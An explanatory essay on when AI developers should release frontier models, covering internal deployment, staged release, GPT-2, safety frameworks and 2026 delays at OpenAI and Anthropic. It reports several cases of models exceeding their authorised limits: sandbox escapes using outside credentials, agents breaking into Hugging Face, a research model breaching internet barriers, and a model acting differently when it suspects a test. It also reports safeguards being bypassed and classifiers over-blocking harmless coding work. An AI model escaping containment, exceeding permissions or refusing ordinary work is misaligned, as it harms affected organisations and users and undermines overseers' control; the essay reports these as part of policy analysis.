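# When to Release an AI Model: The Risks of Moving Too Fast and Too Slowly

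## What a release date is and who sets it

An AI model is a program that a company trains on large amounts of data until it can write text and code, answer questions or carry out tasks on a computer. The company (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known) decides when its own staff, selected partners and paying customers each get access after training ends, and whether the public may download a copy. Disputes over these choices intensified in 2026, as frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached, became good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Some critics think companies release such models too soon, while others think the waiting itself does harm. A related dispute concerns how fast companies should develop AI at all. Delaying a release doesn't necessarily slow development, because a company can withhold a model for a year and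 spend that year training better ones.

### The dates of one model

In ordinary speech the release date is the day a model goes on public sale. Several other dates matter as much.

| Date | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | Testers at most | Everything, unless someone steals a copy |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | Access, but not the code, data and research the model has already produced |
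| Limited release | Selected outside organisations or testers only | Access, but not what partners have learned or built |
| General release | The public, through a product or a paid interface the developer still controls | Access, but not what users have already done |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model and has the hardware to run it | Nothing |

Deployment means putting a trained model to real use, inside the company or outside it. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model before outsiders have it. OpenAI appears to have done this with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Some models are only deployed internally. In August 2026, Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, generating data and long tasks that the model carries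 out by itself, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

Researchers disagree about what counts as internal deployment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) applies the term to every model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining the company's own infrastructure, even if the public can buy the same model. It rejects any definition limited to models that only the developer can use. The broader definition is probably better for a regulator who wants to know what runs inside a laboratory, but the narrower one is more useful for questions of timing because it describes a period with a beginning and an end.

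In the last step, open weights, the developer hands over the model itself by publishing its weights, the file of numbers that determines how it behaves. Not every model goes through every step, and some releases fall between steps. *Beyond Release* (2025) treats release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open systems, and Partnership on AI's *Deployment Guidance* has a category for hosted access with limits on use. A developer can also release one model at two levels of access at once. In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

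Staged release means widening access to one model in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Iterative deployment means releasing successive models in small steps so that developers and society learn from each. Frazier and Reslan (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe iterative deployment as OpenAI's sometimes controversial approach.

Outsiders can see when a model is generally released or its weights are published, but for earlier dates they mostly rely on what the company tells them. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had postponed a training run, *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. Outsiders have the same problem with the date internal deployment starts.

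### Which steps a developer can reverse

A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can switch it off. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after releasing them. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls that required the company to deny foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

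The reversal worked, but it hurt customers. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a law firm's newsletter, warned that any team that had standardised on a single model had just seen how it could vanish without notice. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo its earlier use. Programs written with the model keep running, and attackers still know about any flaws it found for them. Outsiders may have used its answers to train cheaper models, a technique called distillation. One researcher in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave this risk as a reason companies will keep their largest models to themselves and sell smaller ones distilled from them.

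Internal deployment may have more lasting effects than any other hosted use, even though it looks like the easiest step to undo, with no customers to disappoint. If Anthropic stopped using Model 2, it would still have the code and data that Model 2 has produced. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as upstream of public release, because a company that speeds up its research with its strongest model is already shaping which products will exist later, and when.

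Publishing a model's weights is the only release step a developer cannot reverse. A developer that offers hosted access can still publish the weights later. In its comment to the NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, OpenAI recalled that it had cut off hackers who were using its models to help with cyberattacks. Had it published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, and OpenAI could not have stopped them by cutting off their access. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, but the technical point is correct.

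### Two ways to get the date wrong

One error is to release a model before its safeguards are ready or before society is ready for it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block such requests. Even when the safeguards work as designed, society may not be ready, for instance because software makers have not yet fixed the flaws that the model makes easy to find.

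The opposite error is to keep withholding a model after the benefits of release exceed its harms. This comparison should count only the harms that release would add. If attackers already have another model, or a stolen or copied one, that gives them much the same capability, withholding prevents little harm.

Releasing a model too early mostly harms people who had no say in the decision. For example, the model could help an attacker steal records from a hospital that was never a customer of the company that released it. Early release can also be expensive for the company. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, an article in The New Republic, quotes Anthropic telling prospective investors that some capabilities may be discovered only after deployment, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain a model at significant expense.

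A late release harms users who would have gained from the model, defenders who could have used it to repair systems, and the company, which loses sales. Most of the people harmed this way never find out. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He is writing about the development of AI, not release dates, but delay harms patients in both cases.

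Companies have a reason to err on the side of releasing early, because they can measure the sales they lose by waiting, while other people bear most of the damage from a premature launch. But they may prefer to hold back models that are good at AI research, which are very valuable inside the company. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views*, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only a fifth expected public deployment. These are forecasts from a small group, and several other participants thought the answer would vary by company.

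A company can also make both errors with one model. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and the improved classifier it added in June flags ordinary coding and debugging work more often. A programmer whose request is refused for this reason goes without the model's help on that task, as if the model had been withheld, although it is formally on general release.

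A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend, can do damage before release, while it is still working only inside the company. Delaying the release does not reduce this risk unless the company delays internal deployment too.

### An invented timeline

Suppose a developer finishes a model that finds software flaws better than anything on the market. Its staff start using the model on 8 March. On 1 April it gives access to partners who maintain important software, and it plans general release for 1 July. On 15 May a rival puts an equally capable model on general release, but the developer keeps to its plan.

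The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a company uses itself and the best one the public can use. The gap lasts 115 days, from 8 March to 1 July, if the public model must be the developer's own, but 68 days, ending on 15 May, if it can be any model on the market.

A head start is the period in which defenders have a capability that attackers lack. The partners were to have a 91-day head start, from 1 April to 1 July, but the rival's launch cut it to 44 days. In the 24 days before 1 April, only the developer had the model, so no one outside the company had a head start.

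The figure of 44 days assumes that attackers can use the rival's model about as freely as they could have used this one. If the rival's safeguards hold, the head start lasts longer. If someone stole the weights in April, it was shorter, and perhaps nobody knows whether that happened. The 47 days from 15 May to 1 July are harder to judge. Withholding the model no longer keeps the capability from the public, but releasing it might still add harm if its safeguards were weaker than the rival's. If they were as strong or stronger, the developer is probably making the second error.

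### Who can move the dates

Formally, the decision belongs to the company's managers. Anthropic says it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Whoever appoints the managers has authority over them. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, a company owned by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects the majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads these terms to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

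Safety staff influence the date through a safety framework, a developer's published rules tying levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 Sol against the "critical" cyber level of its framework. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the model found the beginnings of attacks on two web browsers but produced no working attack, so OpenAI judged that it had not reached that level. Staff can also object directly. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes OpenAI's halt to GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 to concerns its researchers had voiced.

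Investors and customers mostly push for earlier dates. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so delaying a model by a few months removes a large part of the time it has to earn money. Customers also push for changes to the terms of access. In September 2026, ahead of its share sale, Anthropic promised 85% fewer safeguard interventions on medical and biology questions, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

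Governments can delay a release or bring it forward. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, the US government's first such request before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. The Information reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was the best way to reach a wide release soon. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began, once the Commerce Department had reportedly approved it, according to Politis in *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, complained to Fortune of an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. These interventions concerned outside access, but Amodei has since proposed that regulators should be able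 to block internal deployment too, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

None of these people, however, can decide when a capability becomes available to the world, because any other developer able to build it can release it first, and thieves can steal it. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by about four months. The two figures measure different things, but by either one, a developer that withholds a model delays the capability by months rather than years.

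The government faced the same limit when it acted against Fable 5. It issued the order because of a report that Amazon researchers had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic then found in its own tests that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so these tests are not neutral evidence. If the results are right, the order removed one product while others with the same capability stayed on sale. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. It applies earlier, during development, but one company's pacing does not hold back its rivals either.

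Five positions on timing start from these facts. One is to release early and in small steps, and another is to hold each model back until its safeguards are ready. A third is that delay lets rivals take the lead, and a fourth is that companies should not delay release while they continue development in private. The fifth is that the date is the wrong focus, because other choices, such as who gets access and under what safeguards, matter more. Much of the disagreement is over factual questions: whether public use reveals failures that testing misses, whether defenders fix enough during a head start to justify it, how soon a substitute appears, and how much a company gains from using a model that nobody else has.

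## The case for releasing early and in small steps

OpenAI has argued since 2023 that iterative deployment is the safest way to introduce powerful AI, because early and frequent releases keep each change small. In *Ten years*, an OpenAI anniversary post, Altman called the policy "one of our best decisions ever" and wrote that it had become the industry standard.

### OpenAI's statements from 2023 to 2026

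OpenAI made this argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after it launched ChatGPT. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which made it very difficult to plan without real-world experience. It proposed releasing weaker systems first, watching what happened and correcting course. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would give governments time to regulate and the economy time to adjust, and would let people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". If a company built AGI in private before releasing it, everyone might have only one chance to get it right.

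In the same document, OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. It did not say how it would recognise when that had happened.

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasted two views of AI progress. On the discontinuous view, AGI arrives in a sudden jump, so developers should use today's systems for practice and treat them with more caution than their abilities call for. On the continuous view, which OpenAI now holds, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. The company wrote that if the continuous view is right, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

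In April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) added that society should use each new model to strengthen its defences, for example by repairing open-source software, and that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. By November the company had spent months answering for AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report based on the New York Times, Altman called these incidents lessons and said that facing reality was the only way his company knew to make the technology safe. Twelve days later OpenAI published an essay with a more cautious emphasis. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that the essay proposed that developers should have to show their safeguards are sufficient before they pass successive thresholds of capability.

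### Three claims about what early release achieves

OpenAI usually presents the argument as a whole, but it contains three separate claims, and they call for different kinds of release.

One claim is that developers learn things from use that they can't learn from research alone. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, an early language model, in June 2020. Two years later, OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. Developers can sometimes learn this way without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) said that limited use of a model inside the company had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because it revealed failures that testing had missed. The claim therefore supports internal deployment and limited release as well as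 general release, although a few hundred employees will probably try fewer things than millions of customers.

Another claim is that institutions cope better with several small changes than with one large one. If models can write a passable paragraph one year and a passable essay the next, a school can change its exams in between. It has no time to adapt if the first model it encounters can already complete a whole course. Small steps help only if many people have access to the models, or at least know what they can do, and have enough time to act between releases.

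The remaining claim is political. People can't easily press for rules about a technology they have never seen, so early release gives them a say while decisions remain open. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* that people who had used its tools contributed more effectively to discussion about adopting them. The Tribune's *Balancing capabilities and safeguards crucial for next-gen AI models, says Sam Altman* reports that Altman repeated the point in September 2026, saying the world needs to understand where AI is going and how models perform in real use.

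Releasing a model to the public doesn't guarantee that people will understand what it can do. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do as "immense". Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes learns little about its ability to break into a computer network. A developer can also show people what a model does without giving them access to it. In May 2019, OpenAI published a large collection of text from all four versions of GPT-2 while still withholding the two largest.

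### What happens if a model differs in kind from the last

All three claims assume that capability grows continuously and that developers can learn something about each model from the one before it. The first assumption can hold without the second. Suppose a company's engineers read the code a model writes to check it. The model improves gradually with each version until its programs are too complicated for the engineers to follow. The check then no longer works, and the engineers could not have predicted from their experience with earlier versions when this would happen.

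If a new model differs in kind from its predecessor, developers will have built their safeguards around failures that no longer matter most. Schools and software makers will have adapted to the old model's behavior, and the public will have based its opinions on it. People would still learn from the new model's release, but they would learn from harm that had already happened, and some harms are too large to accept for the sake of learning.

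In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) says one of his main disagreements with OpenAI is over whether AI progress will be continuous. He expects what he calls phase changes, after which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks the worst jumps in capability will probably coincide with the failure of safeguards, because one helps to cause the other. He counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, among the plausible jumps so far. Society got through all of them, which is some evidence that it can absorb a jump, but these models were far weaker than those of 2026.

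Mowshowitz still supports iterative deployment for current models, with suitable precautions, provided developers use it partly to learn when to stop. He would also allow companies to move faster with hosted models than with open weights.

OpenAI's 2025 statement describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Altman wrote in 2026 that the unexpected behaviours of new models would become harder to predict, and he gave this as a reason to deploy iteratively. Unpredictability makes evidence from real use more valuable, but it also makes one model's good behaviour a less reliable guide to how the next will behave. It therefore supports small, reversible trials more than it supports general release.

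### How OpenAI released GPT-2

Both sides of this argument cite the 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from the web. It could write a coherent page about a familiar subject, usually after a few attempts, though it sometimes described impossible things, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI built it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger versions wrote more convincing text.

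OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, announced that the company would release only the smallest version of GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. In May it introduced the term "staged release" for its gradual release of larger versions.

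| Date in 2019 | Version published | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld the larger versions, the dataset and the training code |
| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four versions and shared the two largest with partners |
| August | 774 million | Published a first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2 text and an updated report |

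OpenAI published each version as open weights, so after each stage it could only decide whether to go on to the next size.

The day after OpenAI announced its plan for GPT-2, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics in the field had reacted largely negatively. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. In August, MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that others considered the decision a smart precaution.

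During the nine months, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse in public forums. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and participants showed little technical understanding. The team acknowledged that it couldn't see what skilled criminal groups or governments were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

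Four outside institutions studied GPT-2 at the same time. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*. The last increase was less than a third of the one before, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. But the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI's detector also recognised only about 95% of the largest model's output, and the company had estimated in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a working system would probably need an accuracy of at least 99.9%.

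The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that withholding the full model was unnecessary. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, the delay may have discouraged people who would have misused the full model, or misuse may have happened where OpenAI couldn't see it. The monitoring mostly covered a period when the public didn't have the full model, so it can't show what would have happened if OpenAI had released it immediately.

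By the end of the delay, holding back GPT-2 also kept less from the public. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated the model, and one group of students had published a similar one. Other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a complete test case of staged release.

GPT-2 is a poor test of the continuity premise because OpenAI already had the largest version in February, and its partners at Cornell could measure how convincing that version was before the public got it. In today's iterative deployment, a company that releases one model to learn about the next usually hasn't finished the next one, so it has to predict how convincing that model will be.

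### The dispute of 2025

OpenAI's March 2025 statement used GPT-2 as its example of the discontinuous view. Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI as saying it had treated the model with caution "disproportionate" to its apparent power. The version now online has "outsized" instead.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes him calling the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI published the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step. Brundage denied that anyone had based the decision on an expectation that AGI would arrive suddenly.

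The documents of 2019 mostly support Brundage. In its February announcement, OpenAI justified the delay by what people might do with GPT-2 itself and didn't mention AGI. It did present the decision as an experiment to inform later work, and by November it was openly treating the release as a rehearsal for more powerful models. But a developer could rehearse in this way whether it expected gradual progress or a sudden jump. Altman has since accepted part of this history. He called the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but wrote that it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

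Brundage was more concerned about the burden of proof. He thought the 2025 statement treated concerns as alarmist and meant that OpenAI would "just keep shipping" unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. If the caution over GPT-2 counts as a mistake because nothing bad happened, then every precaution that works will later look like a mistake too. Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement, has since given some support to the case for less caution. According to the programmer Willison's blog, Clark warned about basing policy on imagined future risks, because it is hard to predict when harms will come and how severe they will be. That uncertainty weakens confident predictions of harm, but it equally weakens confidence that the next model will be as harmless as GPT-2.

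### An argument that suits the company making it

OpenAI has a financial interest in iterative deployment because it earns money from the models it releases. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the company, told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like marketing and offered "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world" without proper testing. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* raised a similar complaint in 2026, presenting Altman's principles as a justification for the company's business decisions.

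The argument for early release can be correct even if it is convenient for OpenAI. Critics have also seen a selfish motive in delay, accusing the company in 2019 of withholding GPT-2 for publicity. A more useful test is whether OpenAI follows the argument when doing so hurts its business. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* also concluded that the company's new model needed stronger safeguards before release. Both are the company's own accounts, but they suggest that it doesn't always choose the earliest possible release date.

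The objection is stronger when it concerns who makes the decision. OpenAI promised in 2023 to change course if the harms of deployment came to outweigh the benefits, but OpenAI itself would judge when that had happened, even though much of the damage falls on other people. The capability thresholds it proposed in November 2026 could help if someone outside the company can check them. OpenAI favours basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. It proposed these as shared standards for the industry, but until other developers agree to them, each company still decides for itself.

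The practice in 2019 was better in that the partners who studied GPT-2 published their own results, although their contracts let OpenAI block publication on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended going further and having a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't have to fear losing it after an unflattering finding.

### Frequent releases and small steps

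Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI could do this, because some of its new systems might differ greatly from its earlier releases.

Releasing in small steps works only if capability grows slowly enough. Suppose capability grows by *g* points a month on some test and a company releases a new model every *T* months. Each public step is then *g* × *T* points. If growth doubles, the company can keep the steps the same size by releasing twice as often. But if people need *L* months to learn from one model before the next arrives, *T* can't be shorter than *L*, so the steps can't be smaller than *g* × *L*. If institutions can absorb at most *s* points at a time, the method works only while *g* is no greater than *s*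 / *L*. For example, if learning takes six months and the limit is 12 points, the method works only if capability grows by at most 2 points a month. Above that rate, no release schedule can both keep the steps within the limit and leave people enough time to learn.

Nobody has measured these quantities for society as a whole, but the learning time isn't negligible. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. OpenAI spent nine months releasing GPT-2, but its limited preview of GPT-5.6 in 2026 lasted 13 days. Researchers can keep studying a model after its successor appears, but those findings come too late to affect the successor's release.

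Recent releases suggest that the steps are getting harder to keep small. GPT-5.6 fell short of the "critical" cyber level, but on 1 September 2026, less than eight weeks after GPT-5.6's general release, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached it. A small improvement can take a model across a threshold, so this doesn't prove that the step was large, but crossing the threshold did change which safeguards OpenAI needed. Altman has since spoken of "a new era" with faster improvement between successive models, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Withholding a model can make the next public step larger if the company continues development.

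OpenAI replies that it can slow down. In September 2026 Altman said the company was slowing the models after Astra as needed to do enough safety work. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, published that June, supports an organisation through which the world could slow frontier development so that society's defences can keep pace. This answers Trager but also concedes his point, because if the steps stay small, it is because developers control how fast capability grows, not because they release early.

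## The case for holding a model back until safeguards are ready

Under iterative deployment, developers learn about a model's failures partly by letting them happen. That is tolerable when society can repair the damage, as when a chatbot quotes a customer the wrong refund policy. Advocates of holding models back think frontier models can now cause far worse damage. They want a company to finish and test its safeguards before it releases such a model, even if many customers would benefit from it today.

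### Harm that nobody can undo

The case for waiting is that a company can end a delay whenever it chooses, but may be unable to repair the damage from releasing a model too early. If someone used a model to help build a biological weapon, withdrawing the model wouldn't remove the weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed legislation for risks of this kind, where the possible harm is "severe, difficult to reverse" and frontier models could plausibly contribute to it soon (Anthropic, 2026). Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a patient dies before a treatment arrives, so the difference is one of degree.

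The case for holding a model back is strongest when its weights will be released openly. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, discusses a strong new model whose weights DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published without mentioning any safety tests. It compares this release to that of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. People discovered only after Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model eventually came down from its official page, but copies still circulate widely.

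Safeguards also take time to build. Anthropic tests its models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A model can solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure fell to 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's classifiers also became more precise. In early testing, they blocked about 55% fewer requests on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1, and the company says the protection is just as robust.

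This is decent evidence that a few months of work can make models safer, but Anthropic did the work while it continued to release models, so it doesn't show that withholding them was necessary. The sandbox figures may also overstate how safely Mythos 5.2 behaves. Its outputs expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

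Waiting preserves the option to release later, but that option is valuable only if the developer uses the time to improve its safeguards. If the safeguards are no better after three months, the developer has lost three months of benefits and faces the same decision as before. The option also loses value if a comparable model becomes available in the meantime.

### How a threshold becomes a rule

A company under commercial pressure can always find a reason to think its safeguards are good enough, so safety frameworks set the standard before the model exists. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the think tank Carnegie Endowment in 2024, describes the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, delaying deployment or development until they are. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction,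 the developer must make sure consumers can't easily get that help from it.

People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule, since it requires nothing until a model has the capability. Engineers can also use it to see which safeguards to build in advance.

OpenAI calls its version the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 text, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. At the High level, one step below, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deployment. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, even for models it never releases.

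GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September and began a staged release two days later. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow in the following days, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

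Only 27 days passed between OpenAI's first warning and the start of the rollout. This was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards but sets no minimum delay. Under it, OpenAI held back one capability and sold the rest of the model. This spared most customers a long wait, but the public now relies on Astra's refusals and classifiers for the protection that withholding the model would have provided, and OpenAI itself decided that they were good enough.

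Anthropic faced a similar decision in May 2025, with weaker evidence of danger. In 2023 it had pledged not to release certain models until it had measures to contain them. When it launched Claude Opus 4, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't sure the model could help a novice make a biological weapon but couldn't rule it out. Anthropic therefore applied its stricter safeguards and kept the right to relax them if further tests were reassuring. Under this approach, a company needs evidence that a model is safe before it relaxes safeguards, as advocates of waiting think it should. But TIME pointed out that Anthropic judged its own compliance and faced no penalty for breaking the policy beyond damage to its reputation.

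Thresholds also give companies an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in 2026 partly on this ground, since declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. OpenAI did declare Astra Critical, which counts in its favour, although a company gives up much less by declaring this when general release can follow within days.

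### Why Amodei changed his mind

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the largest AI models. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense then, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently on their own and had little ability to deceive or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

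In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gives two reasons for changing his position. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and progress had become drastically faster since roughly that summer. He was also alarmed that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar motives could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

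He also thinks companies could now use the time well, because current models are capable enough to show how alignment fails. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he has in mind: more careful operations, better alignment, longer testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

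In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't. This omission matters because a promise to stop means little unless someone has said what evidence would trigger a stop.

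Both essays are mainly about the pace of development. A company could follow most of their advice and still release every model on the day it finished testing. But the November essay also announced a hold on releases, and many readers confused this hold with the company's other delays.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the press reported that it had shelved the model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. KTVU reported that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use and for building into other products. In a document dated the next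 day, it described the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a postponement that gave it more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

Customers had a newer Astra 50 days after the press reported the hold. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and acted on it before the public had the model, as advocates of waiting recommend. Outsiders can't easily tell whether GPT-6.2 would pass the tests that GPT-6.1 failed.

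In a separate measure, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through the barriers between it and the internet, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

Anthropic's essay of 30 November described four different delays.

| Measure | What Anthropic delays | How long | Stated reason |
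|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on general release | Public access to new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers fall short of what more capable models require |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | During further testing | Stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining delay | The first stage of training the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protection of the weights from theft, and better alignment |
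| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable | 14 days, as an experiment | A brake on AI improving itself |

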